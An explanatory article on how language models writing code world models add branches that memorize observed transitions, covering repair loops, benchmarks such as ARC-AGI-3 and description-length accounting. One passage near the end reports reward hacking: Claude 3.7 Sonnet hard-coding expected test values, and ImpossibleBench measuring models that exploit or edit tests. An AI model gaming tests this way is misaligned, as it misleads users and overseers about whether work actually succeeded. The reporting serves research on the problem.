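# Special-casing in synthesized dynamics code: programs that memorize observed transitions

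## What a special case in generated dynamics code looks like

A dynamics program is code that predicts what an environment will do next. It takes a state (a description of everything relevant at one moment) and an action, and returns the state that should follow. Since about 2024, researchers have had large language models write such programs, also called code world models, from a short record of an agent's experience in a game or simulated room. One way these programs go wrong is special-casing, in which the language model fits the code to the record by adding if-branches for particular states that occurred in it. The code then predicts correctly for those states but contains no rule that carries over to others.

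### Transitions, programs and planners

The unit of evidence is the transition, one observed step made up of a state, an action and the next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, distinguishes two ways to predict the next state. The language model can predict it directly, with one query per step, or it can write code that predicts it. In the second case, the language model only writes the code, and the world model is the code together with whatever executes it.

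A planner runs candidate sequences of actions through the dynamics program, where mistakes have no consequences, and looks for one whose predicted end state meets the goal. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes such a system for ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of small games. An agent must discover each game's rules by acting, and wasted actions lower its score. The planner searches for a route that ends in a state the program classifies as a completed level. The agent follows the route one action at a time, and the system withholds the remaining steps once the real screen differs from the predicted one.

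Code is appealing largely because it needs little experience. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Fifty actions were enough to produce a program that also worked on levels with more boxes, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn the two-box version. Writing the program used about 400,000 tokens, or $15, and the planner could then run it without querying GPT-4 again. A person can also read the program and correct a single line. The Sokoban result makes the method look slightly better than it is, since the game dates from 1982 and GPT-4 had probably read descriptions of it, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge.

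Code is not necessary either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that had to maintain a runnable model with agents that kept their hypotheses as text, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. All of the agents could run Python. With the stronger of the two models in the main study, the text agents did better than agents with a runnable model alone. Agents that combined a runnable model with simplification prompts and checks against the record did best in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources.

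### A room with a crate and an odd tile

Consider a room 10 cells wide and 10 high. The cell (x, y) is x columns from the left and y rows from the top, counting from zero, so a move down adds one to y. Walls fill the outermost ring, which leaves 64 cells inside. The room holds one crate and an agent, which can move up, down, left or right and pushes the crate by walking into it. The tile at (7, 2) is a different colour from the floor, and an agent that steps on it from any side lands at (2, 7). Neither the agent nor the language model that writes its dynamics program has been given this rule.

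After the agent has walked around and pushed the crate a few times, a language model might write the following.

```python
MOVES = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1),
         "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}

def step(state, action):
    dx, dy = MOVES[action]
    x, y = state["agent"]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if target in state["walls"]:
        return state                  # a wall stops the agent
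    if target == state["crate"]:
        beyond = (x + 2*dx, y + 2*dy)
        if beyond in state["walls"]:
            return state              # a wall stops the crate
        return {**state, "agent": target, "crate": beyond}
    # (any repair goes here)
    return {**state, "agent": target}
```

The Sokoban program in Tang and colleagues' paper has much the same structure. It looks up a displacement for the action, checks the target cell for a wall and, if the cell holds a box, checks the cell beyond it. Neither program contains coordinates from a particular room. The lines for walking and pushing are general rules because each uses one mechanism to cover many states, including ones that nobody has observed.

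Now the agent is at (7, 1), with the crate at (4, 5), and moves down. The program predicts that the agent will move to (7, 2), but the agent appears at (2, 7). This transition is a counterexample, an observed step that the current program predicts wrongly, so the language model has to change the code.

### Three repairs for one surprise

The narrowest of three natural repairs adds a branch whose condition, or guard, checks the agent's cell and the action. We call this the state guard.

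```python
    if (x, y) == (7, 1) and action == "down":
        return {**state, "agent": (2, 7)}
```

The cell guard tests where the agent is going and ignores where it came from.

```python
    if target == (7, 2):
        return {**state, "agent": (2, 7)}
```

The type guard tests what kind of tile lies at the target, and looks up the tile's partner, the cell to which it leads.

```python
    if state["tiles"].get(target) == "teleporter":
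        return {**state, "agent": state["partner"][target]}
```

The type guard requires two more entries in the room description, `"tiles": {(7, 2): "teleporter"}` and `"partner": {(7, 2): (2, 7)}`.

The usual check on a repair is exact replay, which runs the recorded actions through the program and requires every prediction to match. In the notation of Tang and colleagues, where D is the record and T̂ is the program, T̂(s, a) = s′ must hold for every transition (s, a, s′) in D. This constrains the program only on D, and all three repairs pass. Each new branch also has a support of one, meaning that it runs in one observed transition. The repairs differ in how many bits it takes to write them down, but the record alone gives no reason to choose between them. Which one a language model ends up with depends on how its loop of writing, testing and repairing works.

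Programming by example, the older field in which software infers a program from input-output pairs, has long had this problem. *SynGuar* (2021) explains that when there are too few examples, many candidate functions satisfy them all, and one picked arbitrarily may work only on those examples. *Automatic Programming* (2024) gives a simple case in which 2 maps to 4 and 3 maps to 9. A synthesizer can return a program with one branch for the input 2 and another for the input 3, whereas a person would think of squaring.

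The three repairs give different predictions as soon as the agent does something new. Suppose it enters the tile from the left and later reaches a second room of the same size, where a teleporter at (4, 6) leads to (8, 3) and the cell (7, 2) is ordinary floor.

| What the agent does | What happens | State guard predicts | Cell guard predicts | Type guard predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1: enters (7, 2) from above | (2, 7) | (2, 7) | (2, 7) | (2, 7) |
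| Room 1: enters (7, 2) from the left | (2, 7) | (7, 2) | (2, 7) | (2, 7) |
| Room 2: enters the teleporter at (4, 6) | (8, 3) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (8, 3), given the partner |
| Room 2: enters floor at (7, 2) from above | (7, 2) | (2, 7) | (2, 7) | (7, 2) |
| Room 2: enters floor at (7, 2) from the left | (7, 2) | (7, 2) | (2, 7) | (7, 2) |

In the last row, the cell guard is a little surprising. It is the better of the two coordinate-based repairs in the first room but the worse one in the second, because it keeps a teleporter that doesn't exist there and triggers it from all four sides.

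The type guard is the best of the three repairs, but someone or something has to fill in the new tile's partner. If the second room doesn't show where a coloured tile leads, the lookup fails the first time, and the agent has to step on the tile to find out. After that, the repair is one more entry in the room's description, and the rule doesn't change. Like the other two repairs, the type guard also predicts that a crate pushed onto the tile will stay there, which no transition has yet tested.

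These differences can make a planner waste moves. If an agent at (5, 2) has to reach (8, 2), the state guard leads the planner to choose three moves to the right. In the real room, the second move sends the agent to (2, 7) and the third takes it to (3, 7). An agent at (8, 2) could reach (2, 7) with one move to the left, but the program contains the jump only from (7, 1), so the planner goes up, left and down. On ARC-AGI-3, such detours lower the score more than proportionally, since the score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between human and agent actions. The state guard can also be harmless. Lehmann and colleagues prove that a plan succeeds whenever the program is right along the plan's route, even if it is wrong elsewhere, so the error would not affect an agent that always approaches the tile from above.

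### A matter of degree

A special case is a branch whose condition picks out particular observed states instead of a kind of situation. Counting the combinations of state and action that each guard covers shows that this definition does not cleanly separate special cases from general rules. With the agent at (7, 1) and the tile free, the crate can be in any of 62 other cells, so the state guard covers 62 combinations. Adding `and state["crate"] == (4, 5)` would reduce this to the one that occurred. The cell guard applies to entries from four sides, so it covers 248 combinations, of which the agent has seen one. It generalizes over directions and crate positions, but it still applies to only one cell in one room. The type guard covers the same 248 combinations here, plus others in every room that has such a tile.

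The most extreme special case is a program with no rules, which opens the file of recorded transitions and returns the stored answer. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), another system for ARC-AGI-3, rejects any generated program that refers to that file, apparently to prevent this. The paper also describes the opposite extreme, a "lifted rule", which the language model writes once with a variable standing for any object of a type. The program applies the rule to every object of that type, including in later levels. The type guard is a lifted rule, and the language model can write it only because the state records the type of tile at each position. If the state listed only the positions of the agent, crate and walls, the language model would have only coordinates to work with.

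### True exceptions

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its program to replace "accidental special cases" with simpler abstractions. Some special cases are not accidental, because they reflect real exceptions in the environment. If the tile at (7, 2) were a hatch that opened only under an agent coming from above, and the game had no other hatch, the state guard would predict every entry in that room correctly, and the cell guard and the type guard would both be wrong. The code for a true exception can be identical to the code for a memorized transition, so telling them apart requires observing how the environment behaves in cases missing from the record. Here, entering the tile once from (6, 2) would be enough.

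Code that only a few observed transitions support may still express a general rule, because the first evidence of such a rule is often a single odd event. *Mind-Studio* (2026) describes a system that writes game simulators from play and deliberately searches for rare transitions. It explains that most transitions repeat common dynamics, while the rare ones reveal contacts between objects, new objects appearing and controls that depend on context.

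Instructions to the language model therefore have to ask for both short rules and full coverage. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the program for environments in which the agent sees only part of the state. They warn the model that long nested branches "enumerating specific coordinates almost always overfit", and ask for the shortest rule consistent with the data. In the same list of principles, they tell the model to cover every plausible case and never to drop a case that already worked.

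A general condition can explain apparent exceptions. Courtis and colleagues describe a player who tries ten times to move right, moving six times and staying put four times. A careless repair would list the four failures, but one added condition, whether a wall occupies the next cell, explains all ten outcomes. The paper also describes the reverse mistake, in which one rule covers objects that need separate rules, such as a block that moves and a wall that does not. The type guard would be too wide in this way if some coloured tiles in the second room turned out to be decorative.

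### Level data

The other look-alike, the wall map of the room, is harmless but easy to mistake for special-casing because it lists 36 cells by position. This is memorization in a sense, but only of the room's layout, which `step` reads through a general rule about walls. Courtis and colleagues keep a separate category for level information that actions do not alter, such as wall cells, fixed object locations and the key shape that a door requires. *Mind-Studio* likewise supplies static layout, such as a maze's wall coordinates, separately from the transitions that reveal rules.

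Lehmann and colleagues structure the program to separate level-specific setup from shared mechanics. One function constructs each level's starting state from its first screen, and the functions for transitions, rendering and outcomes serve all levels. They instruct the model that writes the code to "encode shared mechanics rather than hardcoding level branches" in the transition function, and to use level-specific starting states or outcomes only when the evidence requires them.

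A program that a language model wrote for Six and colleagues puts a partition wall and a locked door at column 5, and that number appears only in the function that sets up the starting state. The transition function tests what kind of object is in front of the agent and contains no coordinates. The fixed column may be a bad guess about other rooms. If the next room has its partition at column 4, the set-up function is wrong, but the rules for walking, picking up the key and opening the door still hold.

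A practical test for the 10 by 10 room is to move the tile to (3, 3) and see what has to change. With the type guard, two entries in the room's description change and `step` stays the same. With the cell guard or the state guard, someone has to rewrite the rule.

Looking for coordinates inside the transition function is a weaker test, because a memorized transition can be stored in the data instead. Suppose the room's description contained an entry `"jumps": {((7, 1), "down"): (2, 7)}`, and `step` looked up the agent's cell and action there. The function would contain no coordinates but would make exactly the same predictions as the state guard. The key of that table is an event from the record, whereas the key of the partner table is an object in the room. Courtis and colleagues draw a similar line. They let generated programs store the opening state of each level, because the environment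 selects it, but bar the part of the program that predicts rewards from reading that store.

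## How the write, test and repair loop produces special cases

Language models rarely write a correct dynamics program on the first attempt, so researchers put them in a loop. The model writes a program, and a script checks the program's predictions against the recorded transitions. If some predictions are wrong, the model gets the program back with some of the mispredicted transitions and writes a new version. The loop stops when every prediction matches or the budget runs out. This process fixes many real mistakes, but it also lets in branches like the state guard, which tests whether the agent is at (7, 1) and moving down.

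### Three versions of the loop

In WorldCoder, the 2024 system by Tang and colleagues, the agent takes at least ten actions before GPT-4 writes any code. GPT-4 then receives a random subset of the recorded transitions and proposes a program. If the program mispredicts any recorded transition, GPT-4 receives some of the mispredicted ones and revises the code. The system keeps every version and picks one to revise next, favoring those that match more of the recorded transitions. Each unsuccessful revision of a version lowers its chance of being picked again. The system first searches for a program that matches every recorded transition, then for one that also allows some plan to reach the goal, so that the agent has something to try.

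Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, replaced the pool with a tree search, GIF-MCTS. The search starts from a written description of the environment and, in most cases, ten recorded playthroughs. Each node holds a program, and the search can extend the tree in three ways. "Generate" keeps a program's opening lines and has the model write the rest from scratch. "Improve" gives the model the whole program and one transition that it got wrong. "Fix" repairs code that crashes. For each transition, a program scores a third of a point each for correctly predicting the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends.

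*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the loop for text environments such as household tasks and online shopping, where the agent reads descriptions and part of the state stays hidden. The system puts up to 60 transitions in the first prompt, choosing them to include both successes and failures of each kind of action. In each later round, it groups the errors, describes the main pattern in words and asks the model for several candidate revisions. It keeps the best candidate only if it reduces the errors.

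| System | Failures in a repair prompt | Success | If the search falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Some of the mispredicted transitions | Every recorded transition matches, and a plan reaches the goal | Best program after 50 rounds |
| GIF-MCTS | One | Every training transition matches | Best program when the model calls run out |
| PatchWorld | Up to 16, with a diagnosis | No errors left on the replayed transitions | Last program that improved on its predecessor |

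Requiring a complete match makes sense because errors in the program can make planning much worse. Dainese and colleagues tested their programs in a simplified monster-fighting game, scoring planning on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true simulator. A program with an accuracy of 0.71 on the recorded transitions led to a planning score of 0.31, and one that matched them all led to a score of 1.00. Planning scores also lagged behind accuracy in their other environments, often because the program mispredicted how an episode ends. Episode endings are rare in the record, so a program can get them wrong and still match nearly all the transitions.

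### A narrow branch always passes

Suppose the first program correctly predicts 40 of the 41 transitions recorded in the 10 by 10 room, but not the jump from (7, 1). The state guard changes only the prediction for that jump, so the repaired program matches all 41. The language model can copy the outcome from the record without inferring anything about the tile.

A broader repair has to correctly predict every recorded transition it affects. The model might propose that entering row 2 swaps the coordinates, since (2, 7) is (7, 2) reversed. If the agent has already walked onto (3, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 2), this rule predicts the jump but breaks three predictions that were correct. The program now matches 38 transitions, down from 40 before the repair. WorldCoder would keep this version in its pool and might return to it, while PatchWorld would discard it because the errors went up.

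Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, a system that models simulated businesses, warn about the opposite case, in which a revision based on a wrong idea works for the current transition and no others, so they also require a revision to improve predictions on a separate set of validation transitions. The state guard changes only the prediction for one jump, so it would fail this requirement unless the validation set contained the same jump.

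The asymmetry matters even if the model usually tries the broader repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes a narrow branch in 30% of its attempts and that this branch always passes. In the other 70% it writes a broader rule, which passes 40% of the time because the guess is often wrong or the new code has a bug. In any one attempt, the loop accepts a narrow branch with probability 0.30 and a broader rule with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Since the loop retries after every failure, about 52% of the accepted repairs are narrow (0.30 / 0.58). After five surprises, the chance that the program contains no special case is about 3%. This assumes independent attempts, which is not quite right because the model can learn from a failed attempt or give up on the broader rule.

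If the environment is deterministic and fully visible, the same action in the same state always has the same result. No later transition can then contradict a branch that reproduces an observed transition by testing the complete state and the action. Any new transition could contradict a broad rule, so a longer record removes more of the wrong general rules but none of the memorized transitions.

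### One failure at a time

WorldCoder compares the program with the record after every action, so a program that matched every earlier step can have at most one mismatch after the next. In GIF-MCTS, the "improve" prompt contains only one mismatch by design. A single mismatch gives the model little evidence about which features of the situation caused it.

The jump at (7, 1) shows how little exact replay narrows the choice of guard. Six facts describe the moment: the agent's column, its row, the action, the crate's column, the crate's row and the type of the tile ahead. A guard can include or leave out each of these, which makes 64 possible guards. The 32 that include the tile type all pass exact replay, because no other recorded transition involves that tile. Some of the others also pass, including the state guard, which tests the agent's column, its row and the action. The general rule is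 the guard that tests only the tile type.

Comparing a second entry with the first would show the model which of the six facts matters. Suppose the agent later enters the tile from (6, 2), moving right, with the crate at (5, 6). The two events share only the tile type. But the state guard already handles the first event, so it is no longer a failure and the repair prompt may contain only the second, for which the easy repair is to add another branch.

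```python
    if (x, y) == (7, 1) and action == "down":
        return {**state, "agent": (2, 7)}
    if (x, y) == (6, 2) and action == "right":
        return {**state, "agent": (2, 7)}
```

After two more surprises, the four branches together would make the same predictions as the cell guard. Each surprise would mean another failed plan for the agent.

A model's prior knowledge of the world can make up for the missing comparison. Tang and colleagues print the successive programs from one run in MiniGrid, a set of small grid games with keys, doors and boxes. At one point the agent tries to walk through a locked door and stays where it is. The next program checks whether the cell ahead contains a door whose state is "locked", without using coordinates. This general rule was easy to write because GPT-4 had prior knowledge of locked doors and the state description listed the door as an object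 with a name and a lock. If the description lacked a needed object type or variable, the model could not write such a rule.

ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately removed much of this help by building games that don't draw on cultural knowledge a language model could use. Games that look familiar can then mislead the model. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reviewed 160 recorded playthroughs and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and found that both models interpreted unfamiliar mechanics as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Breakout and wasted actions on the analogy.

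### What the score leaves out

All three systems score a program only by its errors, not by its length or by how many states each rule covers. In the room, a program with 41 branches, one for each transition, would get the same perfect score as a program with one rule each for walking, pushing and teleporting. The search also stops at the first perfect program, so if the model happens to write the state guard before the type guard, the state guard stays.

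Dainese and colleagues also ran GIF-MCTS on APPS, a collection of programming exercises with unit tests. They point out that because the "improve" prompt gives the model the correct output for a failed test, the model could memorize the answers and return them without solving the exercise. They therefore drew the examples in the prompts from only half of the tests but scored programs on all of them. For world models, however, they count a program as correct if it reproduces the training transitions.

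Bai and colleagues guard against memorized fits by testing repairs on validation episodes that the model did not have when it wrote the first draft. However, the system also takes the counterexamples for its repair prompts from these episodes, so a branch that copies one of the 16 displayed failures lowers the validation error just as a general rule would. Only the separate test episodes, which the system doesn't use until the end, can distinguish such a branch from a general rule.

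Repair helps on those test episodes. Without the repair loop, the overlap between predicted and actual text fell from 0.69 to 0.60, and an agent choosing actions with the program succeeded in 65.0% of tasks instead of 72.9%, so many of the repairs must generalize. With the strongest of the three language models, repair also removed 78.6% of the errors on the validation episodes. Because the two results use different measures, we can't tell from them how much of that reduction came from copying.

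The same paper also tests deliberate memorization. One version of PatchWorld adds a table that pairs recorded observations and actions with the text that followed, and checks it before using the program's own wording. The table raised text overlap on test episodes from 0.57 to 0.69, because household and crafting games repeat many phrases exactly. But the agent's success rate fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. About two thirds of that drop comes from the maze game, where all the reported success rates are multiples of one sixth, so a single lost episode may explain most of it. The safer conclusion is that memorizing improved the predictions considerably without improving the decisions.

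### Patching an early mistake

Every new version in WorldCoder descends from the program the agent was already using. If that program has the wrong basic idea, most revisions inherit it. The system revises because a world model can run to more than 150 lines, and rewriting it from scratch throws away whatever was right. Tang and colleagues mention earlier research that favoured starting over many times instead of revising, given the same number of tokens, but they found that revision can work only if the system chooses carefully which version to revise.

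WorldCoder's rule for choosing which program to revise can move the search away from a program whose revisions keep failing. With the default settings, the program from the room that matches 40 of 41 transitions starts with an estimated chance of success of 0.84, and the row-2 rewrite that matches 38 starts at 0.80. After five failed revisions, the estimate for the first program falls to 0.49, and the search turns to others. But this happens only if the revisions fail, and a revision that adds a state guard succeeds immediately.

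GIF-MCTS can also return to the root of its tree and write a new program, or keep only the first few lines of an old one. Dainese and colleagues think this variety explains why it did better than their own reimplementation of WorldCoder. With Llama 3, its programs for environments with a fixed list of actions reached an accuracy of 0.84, against 0.79 for the reimplementation. When they removed the "generate" action, so that the search always revised complete programs, performance dropped. This supports the idea that constant patching hurts performance, although the measure was again accuracy on the training transitions. Of the three methods, PatchWorld is the least likely to start over. It bases all its candidates on the current program and stops when none of them is better, even if one has the right idea and a few bugs.

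Rodionov, whose coding agent maintains a runnable model of each ARC-AGI-3 game, suspects the same problem in his own results. The agent's scores varied a lot from run to run. On one game it scored 100% with GPT-5.4 and 57.8% with the generally stronger GPT-5.5. He suggests as a possible explanation that the agent commits too early to an "incorrect or overly specific world model" and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives, despite repeated prompts to replace special cases with simpler code. He did not test this explanation, but as a remedy he proposes having several agents build models independently and letting a controller choose the most general one.

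The ARC Prize traces contain clear examples of early commitment. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model turned its belief into a rule about clicking on each target to fill it, and never recovered. The most common failure in the traces was that the model made a correct observation but didn't develop it further. In a game about dipping a container in paint, Opus had noticed by step 4 that one action rotated the container and by step 6 that another poured the paint, but it never combined these into a plan to turn the container the right way and then dip it.

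These traces record models reasoning about actions, not writing dynamics programs, so they are evidence about how models form hypotheses before writing code. They are also out of date as a measure of ability. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored under 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of the paint game once the test setup let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December with a special test setup. The OpenAI result suggests that some of the failures happened because the models lost their earlier reasoning. A model that can't remember earlier surprises is in much the same position as one whose repair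 prompt contains only the latest failure.

### Programs written from transitions alone

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an environment a language model can recover from transitions. The environment is a toy simulation of a software team with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. One of its rules adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. The researchers tested programs on probes, which are states and actions that exercise each branch of the true rules. When a model with 7 billion parameters received the rules as text, its program got every probe right. When it received only the record of 1,000 random actions, its program scored 0.43.

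Larger models did not predict better. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model also scored 0.43, and a 30-billion-parameter coding model scored 0.33. The coding model scored lower even though its programs fit the training transitions best of the three, reproducing about 0.9 of them.

Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the problem to the data. Random actions seldom build up enough debt for the rule about bugs to show, so several programs fit equally well and even a stronger model can't tell which is right. They supported this with a second experiment, in which a procedure had to find the true rule among 108 candidates. It needed 11.2 transitions on average when it chose actions for which the remaining candidates made different predictions, and 14.7 with random actions. For two of the five hidden rules, random actions never singled out the true rule. The candidates were all versions of the right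 rule with different numbers in it, so the procedure could not pick a special case, whereas a language model writing Python can.

The results are only indirect evidence of special-casing. A pure lookup table would have failed on the second set of probes, in which the quantities were ten times larger. The researchers tested a similar program, which finds the most similar recorded state and returns what happened there. It scored 0.17 on the ordinary probes and 0.00 on the enlarged ones, while the language models' programs scored the same on both sets. Those programs must therefore contain some rules that extrapolate, but they could also contain special cases that no probe triggered, which the scores would not reveal.

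The lookup program also gave the most direct demonstration of what replay can miss. With 10,000 recorded transitions, it correctly predicted every step of all eight test sequences of random play but got only 30% of the probes right. It had no rules, but it could predict the test sequences because they resembled the record.

The loop can also end without either a rule or a working set of special cases. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had models of the GPT-5.4 family write programs for a small board game, but left a tiebreak rule out of the written instructions. The acceptance test used the same random games as the model's prompt, and the model had up to five rounds of repair. The program passed only when no game in the sample had ended by the tiebreak. When he added examples in which the tiebreak applied, the models still didn't work out the rule, however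 many examples they got. He concludes that the models translate rules they have been told instead of inferring new ones, at least in the conditions he tested. The study concerns a missing rule rather than a memorized one, but it gives less reason to expect that more counterexamples alone will move a model from special cases to the general rule.

### The same problem in program repair and coding

Researchers had met the same problem in older systems that repair ordinary software by trying one edit after another until a program passes its test suite. In 2015 Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard examined the published patches of three such systems. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, and most amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Many failed the tests but had been accepted because of faulty scripts. The researchers then built a system that could only delete functionality, and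 it produced at least as many correct patches as the other three. Deleting code and adding a branch for one state are both simple edits that can satisfy the tests without regard to behavior the tests don't cover.

In the same year, Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun gave two repair systems one set of tests and judged the patches with a second set. The patches were unlikely to increase the share of the second set that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to break one as to fix one. Patches were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program. The study also compared the systems with novice programmers, who overfitted to their tests as well.

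In their 2019 paper *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein, Nori and Sharma studied how the programming language itself affects synthesis. The tools they tested propose a program from a fixed grammar, receive a counterexample and try again, a scheme that PatchWorld adapts to language models. The tools solved fewer problems as the grammar became more expressive. The larger search space explains part of this, but they showed that overfitting also contributes, because a richer grammar contains more wrong programs that fit the examples. They also proved a general trade-off between a grammar's expressiveness and the synthesizer's performance. Running several grammars of different richness in parallel helped. In the room, a language whose conditions could mention only types of object would rule out both the state guard and the cell guard. Python allows a condition on any coordinate, so its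 risk of overfitting is high.

Recent coding models also tend to special-case because much of their training rewards passing tests. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, typically after several general solutions had failed. If the model in the invented example above behaved this way, the 30% share of narrow attempts would rise with every failed rewrite, and special cases would make up more than 52% of the accepted repairs.

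ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published later that year, measures how often models exploit tests. They altered the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must violate the instructions. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the time, and more capable models generally passed more often. This figure includes other tricks, such as editing the tests, so the rate of special-casing alone is lower, and newer models have since been released. The rates also don't carry over directly to dynamics programs, because a special case in a coding task violates the instructions, while in the room the model has only the record, and the state guard is consistent with all of it.

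## What a special case costs in description length

If a repair loop counts only errors, a program that memorizes the observed transitions can score as well as one with a few general rules. Penalizing length breaks the tie in favor of the shorter program. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the program and its errors are both measured in bits, and the best explanation of the data is the one with the smallest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*, as Grünwald and Roos (2019) recount in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*.

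### A code in two parts

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the idea that any regularity in data makes the data shorter to describe. A one-line loop can print a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001. For 10,000 coin flips, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. A dynamics program with one branch per transition also writes out its data in full.

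For a dynamics program, imagine a sender who wants to tell a receiver how every recorded transition turned out. The receiver already has the states and actions and lacks only the outcomes. The sender transmits a program, then a correction for each transition that the program gets wrong. The total cost of this two-part code is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where H is the hypothesis (here the program), L(H) is its length in bits, and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to describe the data D once the receiver has the program. A long program can save on corrections, and a short one may need many. Grünwald illustrates the balance with curve fitting. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, but it typically predicts new points from the same source badly. A simpler curve with small errors usually does better, and its total description is shorter.

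An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so a program of L bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^−L, and each extra bit halves the prior. By Bayes' rule, minimizing the two-part sum is then the same as finding the most probable program given the record. Description length therefore acts as a simplicity prior, which favors short programs before any data is seen.

In the idealized theory, descriptions are programs in a general-purpose language, and the length of the shortest program that prints the data is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that this shortest program is the ultimate model of the data. No algorithm can find it for every data set, so practical systems search a limited space. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a 2026 system that uses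 no neural network and searches for the programs that best compress a set of examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of static grid puzzles, in about 30 seconds of processor time each. A language model that writes dynamics programs must also choose among programs that fit the data, but usually nobody computes their lengths.

### The price of a branch

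In the 10 by 10 room, a position is one of 100 cells, which takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The state consists of the agent's position and the crate's, so it takes 13.3 bits. An action is one of four, which takes 2 bits. A whole transition (state, action and next state) therefore takes 13.3 + 2 + 13.3 = 28.6 bits. If we assume another 20 bits for the branch's syntax (the `if`, the comparison and the `return`), a branch that memorizes one whole transition takes 48.6 bits.

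Suppose the program for walking and pushing from the first section takes 500 bits. It has roughly 460 characters without comments, so this assumes an encoding that uses about one bit per character of ordinary Python. Ten memorizing branches take 486 bits and eleven take 534, so the general program is shorter from the 11th transition on, and the gap grows by 49 bits with every transition. The memorizing program needs 1,992 bits for 41 transitions and almost 48,600 for 1,000.

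The jump from (7, 1) to (2, 7) is less clear-cut because the walking rule gets it wrong. The sender can leave the program alone and list the jump as an exception. With 1,000 recorded transitions, identifying the jump takes 10.0 bits and giving the correct next state takes 13.3, for a total of 23.3. The cell guard, a branch that tests whether the agent is about to enter (7, 2), takes 20 bits of syntax plus 6.6 bits each for the tile and the destination, or 33.3 in all. The state guard, which tests the agent's own cell and the action, takes 2 bits more than that to specify the action, even if its second comparison adds none.

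| Treatment of the jumps, in bits | One entry seen | Entries from two sides | Entries from all four sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| List each as an exception | 23.3 | 46.5 | 93.0 |
| One cell guard | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One state guard per side | 35.3 | 70.6 | 141.2 |
| One memorizing branch per entry | 48.6 | 97.2 | 194.3 |

After a single jump, leaving the program unchanged gives the shortest description. With two or more supporting transitions, adding the cell guard gives a shorter one. The state guard and the branch that memorizes the whole transition never give the shortest description. The memorizing branch would be shorter than a listed exception only if naming the exception took more than 35.3 bits, which would require a record of about 40 billion transitions.

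After one jump, the cell guard is 10 bits longer than the exception, so the Bayesian odds are about 1,000 to 1 against it. After two jumps, they are about 9,500 to 1 in its favour. These odds aren't credible, because they depend on the 20 bits we assumed for syntax and on how the sender writes corrections. The crate doesn't move during a jump, so a correction could give only the agent's new cell. One correction would then take 16.6 bits and two would take 33.2, about as many as the guard, so the guard would be clearly shorter only from the third jump.

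A list of exceptions is also equivalent to assuming a small error rate. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write Python programs that predict another agent's next action. They assign probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicts, divide ε equally among the other actions, and weight each program by its prior times the resulting likelihood. If we do the same for next states in the room, with ε = 1/1,000 and 9,999 other states, a wrong prediction adds log₂(1,000 × 9,999) = 23.3 bits to the description length, the same as a listed exception.

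### Decision trees with exceptions

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, worked out this kind of accounting for decision trees, which are nested if-statements that sort objects into classes. Their example lists the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind on 14 Saturday mornings, and whether each morning was suitable for some activity. The sender has to transmit the suitability column.

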